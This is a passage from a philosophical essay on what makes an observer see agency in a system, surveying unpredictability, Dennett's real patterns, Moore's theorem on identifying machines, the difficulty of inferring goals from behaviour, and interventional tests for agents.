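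In a letter of October 1674, the philosopher Spinoza gave an older version of the argument. He imagined a stone that something else had set in motion. If the stone could think, and knew that it was trying to keep moving, it would believe that it was completely free and kept moving only because it wanted to. Spinoza thought people were in the same position, because they know what they desire but not what caused the desire. He makes the same point in *The Ethics* with an infant who thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk man who thinks he freely says things he later wishes he hadn't.

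Spinoza was arguing against people's belief in their own freedom. The infant in his example wants milk and would still want it after learning what caused the desire. Its reaching for the bottle would still be easiest to explain by that goal. His argument therefore counts against uncaused choices, but something can be an agent, in the sense of pursuing goals using information, without making any. The infant also differs from the stone regardless of what either knows about causes. If someone moves the bottle, the infant reaches in a new direction, while the stone would stay on its path.

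### Surprise without agency, and agency without surprise

The weather is hard to predict, but few people now think it makes choices. The ignorance view can treat it like a die, since forecasters run many simulations from slightly different starting conditions and count how many produce rain. The view also fits the history of lightning, which people once took as punishment from Zeus. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, uses this example to argue that we attribute actions to mechanisms we cannot see or do not understand. He believes that if we could follow everything that happens in a brain, it would look to us like an apple falling.

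But lacking a model of something is not enough to make it look like an agent. A doctor may not know why a patient's rash comes and goes, and a driver may not know why the car rattles, but neither is likely to conclude that the rash or the car is making decisions. The people who blamed Zeus for lightning also lacked a model, but they could also point to a goal, punishment, that seemed to explain where and when it struck.

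Step 2 has exceptions too. Someone may know that a friend will hand in a wallet she finds in the street. This prediction is reliable because it is based on what the friend cares about, so it gives little reason to think she has no goals. An observer can also often predict where an agent will end up without being able to predict how it will get there. Even the programmers of a strong Go program, for example, usually cannot predict its next move, but they can predict that it will beat them.

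Some predictable behaviour looks mechanical. A strong player of fighting games may tell a weaker one that he plays like a robot, because the weaker player answers a certain attack the same way every time and loses every time. A player who always found the best answer would be just as predictable but would probably seem skilled. The weaker player looks robotic because he fails to adjust. This is a problem for Chvykov's hypothesis that mistakes make things look like agents, since a repeated mistake seems to have the opposite effect.

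Evidence that a system has a purpose can grow as the system becomes more predictable, whereas the ignorance view implies the reverse. Defenders of that view sometimes mention a tornado, which can seem to have a mind of its own if it keeps turning towards someone who is trying to escape. If it were equally likely to turn left or right each time she changed direction, it would follow her ten times in a row by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. After ten such turns, she would have good reason to suspect that something was steering it, but the turns would no longer surprise her because she would expect it to go wherever she went.

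If a tornado follows a person who is running away, that doesn't prove it has a purpose. The person's running might somehow disturb the air and draw the tornado along, and a bumper sticker follows its car without having any purpose. It would be better evidence if the tornado went around a hill to reach the person, as Romeo climbed the wall to reach Juliet.

### Too complex to simulate, simple enough to describe

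Another commenter on Chvykov's simulation suggested that we see agency in systems of intermediate complexity. A pendulum is so simple that people can picture its next swing without thinking about goals. Nobody can simulate a dog's brain, but "it wants to bury the bone" is a short description that predicts much of what the dog does. The minute-by-minute movements of a share price are so complicated that describing them by goals doesn't help.

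One can put the proposal more exactly. Let *C* be the longest description that an observer can work with, and let *L* be the length of the shortest useful description of a given kind. The observer sees an agent when

*L*(goals) ≤ *C* < *L*(mechanism).

This improves on the ignorance view because the observer must be able to explain the behavior by goals, as well as be unable to explain it by a mechanism. The doctor cannot explain the rash in either way, so the rash doesn't look like an agent. The proposal also implies that learning can make a system look either less or more like an agent. Someone who learns to program may stop seeing a game character as an agent, and someone who learns chess may start to see plans in moves that used to look arbitrary.

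Chvykov liked the idea of a middle range but doubted that understanding an algorithm would stop us from seeing an agent. The program that moved his point was simple enough to understand fully, but its search for a plan was partly random, so nobody could fully predict the point's movement. He wondered whether the middle range was one of randomness instead of complexity. That would be a problem for the ignorance view, under which randomness we know about should not look like agency. The middle-range proposal also does not easily explain his clips. Only the faltering point looked alive to him, even though he understood the program equally well in every clip and the smooth crossing had a short description, "it is heading for the better valley".

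### Gadgets that do as they please

Psychologists have tested whether unpredictability leads people to attribute minds to machines. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, proposed that people do this partly from a basic desire to understand and control their surroundings. They began with two surveys of students. The more often students had trouble with their computers, the more they felt that the computer had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others).

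In an experiment, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, half of which seemed unpredictable. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. Participants were asked to take the questions literally as they rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions.

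Waytz and colleagues then asked 23 people in a brain scanner whether such gadgets had minds of their own. In another experiment, 55 museum visitors typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo. It answered at random, but gave five yeses and five noes in one version, and eight of one answer and two of the other in the other versions. The table shows the average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Unpredictable | Predictable |
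|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets they read about | 1–7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Gadgets, rated in the scanner | 1–5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Asimo | 1–5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |

Unpredictability raised the ratings every time, but they stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Most people evidently did not think Clocky had a mind, though they found the idea slightly less implausible for the unpredictable version. The difference in ratings between the Asimo that answered yes and no equally often and the one that mostly answered yes was not statistically significant.

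In the scanner, the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that people use when they think about other minds. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that the ratings were not merely figurative. But the region also responds to rewards and prediction errors, so the scans alone cannot establish this.

These experiments also may not have tested the kind of unpredictability that the ignorance view is about. Readers knew that Clocky would do one of two things, which is closer to a coin toss than to having no model. In addition, the owner decided what the predictable clock would do, so readers may have rated the unpredictable one higher because something other than the owner seemed to be deciding. Participants did rate the unpredictable gadgets as much harder to control (2.9 against 5.1 out of 7).

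A simpler explanation would be that people think of humans as unpredictable, so an unpredictable gadget reminds them of a human. Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people, and 24 said that predictable movement was more typical of a human. In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, by contrast, participants expected a human to vary their behaviour more than a laptop or either of two robots, and they closely associated varied behaviour with having internal states. Varied behaviour need not be unpredictable, though, because a person who knows why someone acts differently on different days may predict all of it.

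Waytz and colleagues also changed how much people wanted to predict a robot while keeping its behaviour the same. They showed 63 people videos of a robot that stopped before it finished an action, such as putting away dishes. Those who could earn a dollar for each correct guess about what came next rated the robot higher on having a mind than those who only watched (2.20 against 1.65 out of 7). The group offered money also rated the robot somewhat higher on traits such as efficiency and strength, and the experiment did not show a larger effect on mental traits.

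Their final experiment matters most for the ignorance view. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers told them to imagine that two of these had a humanlike mind, and to describe the behaviour of the other two objectively. People felt slightly better able to understand and predict the two they had imagined with a mind. This result would be strange if calling something an agent only expressed a failure to predict it. It makes more sense if people use goals and beliefs to predict things that puzzle them. However, the experiment measured only how confident people felt, not whether their predictions improved.

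### A robot with human timing

A machine's behavior can also vary in small, unsurprising ways. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, had pairs of people do a button-pressing task, each person beside an iCub humanoid robot. Sometimes a program controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes the other member of the pair controlled them from another room. The program's reaction times stayed within the human range, but the pattern of fast and slow responses was not human.

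People could recognize better than chance when a human was in control, but they could not tell when the program was, according to IIT, the Italian research institute where the team worked. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that the range of variation might be one of the hints people use to judge whether a robot is humanlike. Both versions of the robot varied their timing, so the result does not show that people would have recognized a program behind perfectly regular timing. People were also judging whether a human was pressing the buttons, and they could think that none was and still see the robot as pursuing a goal.

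### A robot that looks at the wrong brick

Surprising behaviour had less effect in an experiment with a robot that did not look human. In *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*, Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch put a robotic arm inside a flexible tube, so that it looked like a faceless pillar. They showed 108 people videos of it in three scenes. In one, the robot faced three blue bricks and a yellow one, and looked either at the yellow brick, as the researchers thought people would expect, or at the blue ones. In another, it either followed or ignored a moving hand. The robot also moved either stiffly or more expressively.

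After each scene, participants moved a slider towards either a mechanical explanation, such as "The robot inspects blue objects", or one that mentioned preferences or interests, such as "The robot prefers looking at blue". Of the participants, 77 leaned on average towards the mechanical explanations and 31 towards the others. Ten of those 31 had seen the version in which the robot behaved surprisingly and moved expressively, compared with the eight or so expected if the 31 had been split evenly across the four versions.

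The experiment by Bossema and colleagues gives little support to step 1 of the ignorance view, though it doesn't refute it. They conclude that the results confirmed that surprising behaviour makes people more likely to see intentions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they did not check whether viewers were surprised.

They also describe earlier work by Terada, who found that unexpected behaviour could lead people to see a robot as intentional. Terada argued that this happens when people cannot blame the behaviour on a fault in the machine. In another study, people were more likely to attribute goals to a chair and a cube that reacted to them than to ones that moved in a regular cycle. A chair that reacts to a person, like the tornado that follows someone, becomes easier to predict once the person notices the connection.

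### What newly hatched chicks approach

In *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*, Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2022) tested what newly hatched chicks prefer before they have seen anything else. Unlike adults, the chicks had not had years to learn that machines are regular and animals less so. The researchers hatched them in darkness and placed each one between two screens. On one screen, a large disc moved now and then, and a quarter of a second later three small discs moved to gather around it, like chicks returning to a hen. On the other, the discs made similar movements in a random order and in random directions.

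The researchers expected the chicks to prefer the hen-like display, but most went to the random one. They then changed the displays to find out why, using 46 new chicks each time.

| What the screens showed | First went to the regular display | First went to the random display |
|---|---|---|
| All the discs | 11 | 35 |
| All the discs, with the small ones as outlines | 15 | 31 |
| Only the large disc | 24 | 22 |
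| Only the small discs | 23 | 23 |
| All the discs, with regular timing but no gathering | 16 | 30 |

The chicks preferred the random display only when they could see both kinds of disc. They showed no preference when they saw only one kind, although its movements were still more variable in the random display, so they were not simply drawn to variety. The last row shows that a difference in timing was enough to produce the preference. The chicks preferred displays in which the large disc's movement did not predict when the small ones would move. When both displays had regular timing and only one included gathering, 18 chicks went to the display with gathering and 28 to the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

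Lemaire and colleagues suggest that the fixed delay may have made the discs look too mechanical to be animals, since real animals do not respond after exactly the same interval every time. If so, even an animal with no visual experience treats some unpredictability as a sign of life. Alternatively, the chicks may have found the regular display too easy to understand and approached the more puzzling one. We cannot tell from a chick's approach whether it took the discs for agents or was just more interested in them.

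In one study that Lemaire and colleagues describe, dogs seemed to use predictability in the opposite way. They appeared to treat an object as an agent only if it responded to every spoken command from a person, after a nearly constant delay. The effect disappeared when the object's responses became less reliable. Later experiments with dogs gave mixed results, so the contrast between the species may come from differences in procedure.

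### If an observer could predict everything

These experiments moderately support a weak form of step 1, that surprising behavior can prompt people to attribute a mind to a system, especially when no fault explains the behavior. They cannot settle step 4, because what prompts people to see something as an agent may differ from what makes it an agent.

Biehl tried to define action without relying on the ignorance of any particular person. He worked with simple model universes in which everything changes according to fixed laws. In these, an entity acts if a different entity could have been in its place, with everything around it the same, and then done something else. Because the surroundings would have been the same either way, no observer in them could have known which entity was there or predicted what it would do.

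This makes unpredictability a fact about the universe rather than about one observer, but it is not enough for agency. A timer with one second left can look the same from outside as a timer with a minute left, but only the first is about to turn off the light. If timers count as entities, the definition treats turning off the light as an action. Biehl calls his definition deliberately weak and leaves the pursuit of goals as a separate question. He also didn't want purely random events to count as actions, because nothing inside the entity leads to them.

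Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, goes further and concludes that agents are constructs of observers and do not exist in themselves. Her argument depends on where observers draw boundaries. A system that pursues a goal ends up in much the same state from many different starting points, so it loses the information about where it started. The laws of physics do not destroy that information, so it must have moved outside the boundary.

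Her example is a gas in two chambers. An imaginary demon opens a door whenever a molecule comes from the right and closes it to molecules from the left, so all the gas ends up on the left. An observer who leaves out the demon can say that the gas "wants" to shrink, and will correctly predict what the gas does. If the observer includes the demon and its memory of where each molecule came from, no information has been lost and the gas no longer appears to have a goal.

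Samengo qualifies her conclusion. If the demon works only on weekdays, an observer who credits the gas with a goal will make bad predictions every weekend, and people who see intentions behind everything generally predict badly. Observers may choose the boundary, but the resulting description can still fail to predict what happens.

### Four choices and a real pattern

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more precise claim about what depends on the observer. They start from a definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adjusts what it does to pursue it. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a choice:

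- **A boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **A set of causes to consider.** The same system can come out as an agent or not, depending on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- **A test for meaningful goals.** Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the goal of giving that setting.
- **A standard for adapting.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule does.

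These choices make up a frame, and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

Their claim differs from the ignorance view, though the two are easily confused, because none of the four choices is about what the observer can predict. A programmer and a user who made the same choices would have to agree on whether the program was an agent, however much more the programmer knew. Similarly, a passenger is still relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, regardless of what anyone knows. Once we choose the train or the platform, the passenger's speed is a matter of fact.

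Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Any behaviour fits some goal, as the broken thermostat shows, but some goals predict more than others. An observer who assumes that a working thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees can predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window. Assigning a goal to the broken one adds nothing to the observation that its output never changes. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers might choose frames by how well those frames predict or explain behaviour, and credit the idea to Dennett's intentional stance.

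Dennett thought the success of such predictions showed something about the world. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, he argued that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail. A picture of black bars with a few stray dots contains a pattern because "evenly spaced bars, with some errors" is much shorter than a list of all the dots. The pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behavior.

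Dennett had already answered the argument from a perfect predictor in an earlier essay, *True Believers*. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of them as having beliefs or desires. A woman's husband calls to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and the human's success would look like magic to them. Dennett concluded that they would be missing something real, because the prediction holds whichever route the car takes and however its particles move.

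In terms of the middle-range proposal, the Martians have an unlimited *C*, so they never need to describe anyone by goals. But the description by goals is still shorter than the one by mechanism, whatever the value of *C*. The observer's limits therefore explain why people rely on the pattern, but the pattern would exist without those limits.

Dennett allowed that two people can find different patterns in the same data if one accepts more errors in return for a simpler description, and he thought there might be no further fact about which of them was right. Abel and colleagues say something similar about choosing a test for goals. On this view, agency can depend partly on the observer, but it doesn't depend on whether the observer is surprised. The description "It is trying to reach the better valley, but sometimes plans badly" fits Chvykov's point in both the smooth clip and the faltering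 one, and it remains just as accurate when the observer knows exactly how the program works.

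## How the explanations can be told apart

Anyone who can read Chvykov's program can find out why the point faltered. Most observers cannot look inside the system, so they have to use its behaviour to choose between a mistake, a hidden input, an internal cause and a change of mind. Often they cannot tell which it was, however long they watch.

### A dog that cowers when a car passes

W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a visit to a friend's house. As a car goes past outside, the friend's dog rushes to a corner and cringes. The visitor sees no reason for this until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago.

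The accident is a hidden input because it came from outside the dog and the visitor did not see it. But it can affect the dog today only through something it left behind, such as a change in the dog's brain. Someone who could read that trace could predict the cringing from the dog's present state, without knowing about the accident. The hidden input and the internal state are therefore earlier and later parts of one chain of causes here, rather than rival explanations.

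Ashby makes the same point with a calculator that outputs a 1 or a 2 depending on a magnetic mark on a tape. The mark depends on whether an operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape predicts the output from the machine's present state, while one who cannot see it has to know whether the operator closed the switch, and will say that the machine has a memory. Ashby concluded that memory is not a wholly objective property of a system, because observers use it to make up for the parts they cannot see.

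That goes a little too far, since the mark is on the tape no matter who is looking. But an observer who can see neither the tape nor the switch cannot tell from the output alone which of them is responsible.

### How many machines fit

Even a simple machine could work in several different ways. Suppose that at each step a toy robot meets either a wall or open floor, and either turns or rolls on. If it has no internal state, it can follow only four rules: always turn, never turn, turn only at walls, or turn only on open floor. An observer who knew the robot had no internal state could identify its rule by showing it one wall and one stretch of open floor.

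If the robot also has one hidden bit, an internal state with two possible values, there are four combinations of bit and surroundings. For each combination, the robot's table specifies one of two movements and one of two new values for the bit. That gives four possible entries per combination, and 4⁴, or 256, possible tables. In 64 of them, the robot's response to its surroundings is the same whatever the bit is, so its movements don't reveal the bit. In the other 192, the bit affects how the robot responds to a wall, to open floor or to both.

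There are (2*n*)²ⁿ possible tables with *n* internal states. *Solitons in 3-State Mealy Automata* (Maeno, Tsujimoto and Yura, 2024) reports a computer search of all 46,656 three-state tables for ones that behave like solitary waves.

Suppose the robot meets a wall at every step, turns ten times and then rolls on at the eleventh. An observer who had settled on the rule "turn at walls" would see a change of course. If the robot follows a fixed table and nothing else is acting on it, it must have at least 11 internal states. With fewer, it would have been in the same state twice by the eleventh step, and since its surroundings never changed, it would have kept turning. But there are about 3 × 10²⁹ tables with 11 states, and the observer still doesn't know whether a hidden input or chance was responsible instead.

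In 1956, the mathematician Edward F. Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine among all possible ones. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that this is because any rule that fits the observations could be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger machine that has not yet shown all its behavior. A robot that has turned at a thousand walls might not turn at the next one. Observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum.

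Fields stresses that scientists can still build models of a system and test them, as long as they don't assume a model is complete. Moore's result also applies only to a completely unknown machine. If the observer has another reason to limit the number of states, such as having seen the robot's circuit board, the list of candidates is finite and experiments can shorten it.

### The same behaviour with different goals

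Suppose an observer somehow knew what a person would do in every possible situation. Moore's problem would be gone, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the person's goal would still be in doubt. They divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors, so

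planner(reward function) = behaviour.

Knowing the behaviour doesn't reveal the two parts, much as knowing that two numbers multiply to 6 doesn't reveal the numbers. Imagine a man who walks to the dentist, stops at the door and goes home. Most people would say that he wanted treatment but panicked, or that he decided his tooth could wait. His behaviour also fits these explanations perfectly:

- He wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule that takes him to the door and back.
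- He wants to walk to the door and back, and does so flawlessly.
- He wants to do anything but walk to the door and back, and always does what he wants least.

Watching the man in other situations would not help, because one can build the same three explanations for everything he would ever do.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not favour a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three odd explanations add very little to that information, so they are among the simplest possible. A sensible explanation has to add more, because it must also specify which actions are errors and how serious they are.

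Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, citing evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that people disagree about which choices are rational. They do prove that, for any reasonable programming language, an observer cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. For every explanation in which the man wants treatment, there is another, about equally simple, in which he wants to avoid it and his planner pursues the opposite of what he wants.

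Yet people often judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Most of us assume, for example, that nobody walks to a dentist's door for its own sake. Orseau and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they compared agents with devices, because they allowed only four goals, each of which was to reach a balloon. Such assumptions are probably reliable when applied to people, but less so for an unfamiliar animal or program.

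Some observers can also examine how the system works inside. Chvykov's program keeps the utility of each position separate from the search for a plan, so a reader of the code can tell which one caused the wrong steps. A brain is unlikely to separate the two so clearly.

### Changing one thing at a time

An observer with a short list of plausible explanations can often tell them apart by intervening. Ashby describes the basic method, which is to change one thing, hold everything else fixed and see whether the behaviour changes. People do this when they try the switches in an unfamiliar room to find the one that works the light, and they don't need to know anything about the wiring to do it.

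One trial can mislead, though. In an example of Ashby's, the next value of a variable *y* is

*y*′ = 2*uy* − *z*.

An input that does nothing in one test may still have caused the change of course, because its effect can depend on the system's state. If *y* and *z* are both 0, changing *u* from 0 to 1 makes no difference to *y*′, but if *y* is 1, the same change raises *y*′ from 0 to 2. Similarly, the smell of food may have no effect on a dog that has just eaten but draw the same dog across the room before dinner.

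Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a customer on the far side of a bridge when it turns left onto a longer road. The road leads past the robot's depot to another bridge. Here are four possible explanations:

- The robot is still making the delivery but has planned a needlessly long route.
- A radio beacon steered it to the left.
- A timer inside it swings the wheels to the left every ten minutes.
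- It received a radio message that the customer had cancelled, gave up the delivery and set off for the depot.

The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming the robot has a goal even when the beacon or the timer interferes with its steering.

| Test | Mistake: bad route | Hidden input: beacon | Internal cause: timer | Change of mind: delivery given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the situation exactly | Turns again, unless the mistake was a chance slip | Turns again if the beacon is still on | Turns again if the timer starts at the same point | Turns again if it starts with the delivery and gets the message |
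| Block radio signals | Same turn | No turn | Same turn | No turn |
| Change what the turn achieves | Route changes if the customer moves | Same turn wherever they are | Same turn wherever they are | Route changes if the depot moves |
| Alter the internal state | No turn if it has longer to plan | Same turn | Turn comes at a different time if the timer is reset | No turn if the message is deleted |
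| See whether it corrects itself | Turns back if it notices, and may go straight on next time | Heads for the customer once out of range, but turns left again next time | Heads for the customer after the swerve, but swerves again later | Continues to the depot |

Two tests are enough to tell the four possible causes apart in this example. Blocking the radio prevents the turn if the cause was the beacon or the message, but not if it was a bad plan or the timer. Moving the customer and the depot then separates the beacon from the message and the bad plan from the timer, because a turn caused by the beacon or the timer doesn't depend on the robot's destination.

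Blocking the radio would not be enough by itself, because the message and the beacon are both hidden inputs. With Clever Hans, Pfungst likewise used two tests, blocking the horse's view of the questioner and giving the signal at the wrong moment.

### What can go wrong with the tests

Repeating the situation separates some explanations much better than others. If the robot wrongly turns left by chance 12% of the time, and a beacon would make it turn left every time, two more left turns multiply the odds of a beacon over a chance error by about 70. But they don't help separate the beacon from a bad plan that the robot produces every time. Chvykov's point made most of its errors near decision points, so restarting it there would often have produced more wrong steps.

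An exact repetition may also be impossible, because the first test can change the system. Ashby's dog, for example, has heard one more car go past by the second test. An experimenter can restore a program from a saved copy, but if the program makes random choices, the experimenter must restore the random numbers too. In the accumulation model of the dot experiments, a change of mind doesn't have to recur even when the dots are identical, because noise in the nervous system can lead someone to reverse a choice on one trial and keep it on the next.

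Changing only an animal's internal state is hard, as the dispute over what the current did to Delgado's bull shows. Even in the robot, restarting the computer to reset the timer might also delete the message.

Waiting for a correction has a different weakness, because someone who changes their mind may change it back, and this can look the same as correcting a mistake. If the customer reinstated the order, the robot would turn round on the way to the depot even though it had made no error.

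The explanations can also be true together. For example, the robot may have changed its mind because it misread a message meant for another robot, which would be a mistake about a hidden input. Blocking the radio would then prevent the turn, moving the depot would change the robot's route, and telling it about the error would send it back towards the customer. No single column of the table predicts all three results, but the first would show that the turn depended on the message, the second that the robot was heading for the depot, and the third that it had turned by mistake.

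The results of Moore, and of Armstrong and Mindermann, apply to all of these tests. A more complicated robot could behave the same way in every test so far, and an observer could always say that the robot's goal was to do exactly what it did. The tests only help the observer choose among explanations they already consider plausible.

### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used one of these tests to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent because the method considers only what a system actually does.

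Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time. The figures swap, and a mouse that understands the ice should choose left in order to end up on the right. Moving the cheese to the left-hand square most of the time, on the original ice, should also make it choose left.

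The next step is to check why the mouse adapts. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse had been choosing a side to get the cheese, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. If its choice still changed with the position of the cheese, the mouse would be reacting to the cheese for some other reason.

The mouse has to know about each change, because otherwise its failure to adapt shows only that it didn't know. Kenton and colleagues suggest making the same change on every trial so that the mouse can learn about it. People are easier to test because the experimenter can tell them about the change.

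This definition captures much of the difference between an agent and an automaton, and it doesn't depend on whether the observer is surprised. The moving point in Chvykov's clips could meet the definition in both the smooth clip and the faltering one, since a program that received a new landscape before planning would send the point to wherever the better valley now was. But there are several objections to the definition.

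Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. This excludes some things that seem to pursue a goal. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat is therefore not an agent, but they say that the thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They treat most programs that learn by trial and error the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually does not.

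Including the process that created a system makes the test very easy to pass. A spinal reflex would have evolved differently in a world where it had different effects, so a reflex together with evolution might also pass. A remote-controlled robot would pass with its operator but not alone. The test can show an agent is somewhere within a boundary, but the observer has to choose the boundary.

The observer also has to decide beforehand what counts as a system's policy. A ball takes a different path if someone reshapes the slope, but we would say it is following the same rule on different ground. One option, suggested by Kenton and colleagues' repeated trials, is to treat the policy as fixed within a trial and able to change only between trials. But when people change their minds, they often change their policy in the middle of a single trial because of one event.

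Mistakes also make it harder to tell whether a system is an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes that agents always choose the best available action and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Real agents don't reliably meet either condition. If the mouse adapted to the slippery ice only two times in three, an observer would have to decide whether that was enough to call it an agent. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds an agent's decisions, but it may then also identify decisions where there are none.

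### Why behaviour may not be enough

A system can move in complicated ways without controlling what happens. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns against mistaking motion for control, or structure imposed from outside for choice. It measures control by how much information a system's choice of actions carries about what happens afterwards. A system has one bit of control if it has two actions that reliably lead to different results, and none if it has only one possible action, however much it moves. The paper confirms this in a small model with a single action, which scores zero over one, two and three steps even though its state keeps changing.

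A toy programmed to visit one balloon and then another would score zero on this measure if it could do nothing else. But an observer who sees it change direction once cannot tell whether it could have kept going straight.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue more generally that behaviour alone cannot establish agency. They point out that agency is a capacity that circumstances can hide, just as the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. Systems that behave the same way can also work very differently inside. If we infer agency only from behaviour, they argue, behaviour becomes our standard for agency, and a good imitation of agency will count as agency.

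The poker example counts only against relying on a few games. A skilled player would win more often over thousands of hands, so a longer test would reveal the difference. The argument from different mechanisms is harder to answer. One chess program might plan its moves while another looked up the same move for each position in an enormous table, and nobody could tell them apart from their games. Both might qualify as agents, as might AlphaGo's reactive network, if an agent is any system whose behavior is best explained by goals. But if agency requires certain processes inside the system, the program with the table might not qualify, however well it played.

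Kagan and colleagues divide systems into three classes by how they process information internally. Class I systems, such as simple reflexes, only react to their inputs. Class II systems have a memory but always process information by the same rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done before. They argue that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that this alone is not enough.

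This would rule out the chess table, but the line between Class II and Class III may not be a fact about the system alone. We can describe any rule that changes with experience as a fixed rule with a larger memory, by counting the part that changes as memory. We could say that Ashby's dog has a new rule for responding to cars, or that it has the same rule as before and a memory of being hit by one. Even an observer who could examine the dog's brain would have to decide which parts to count as the rule.
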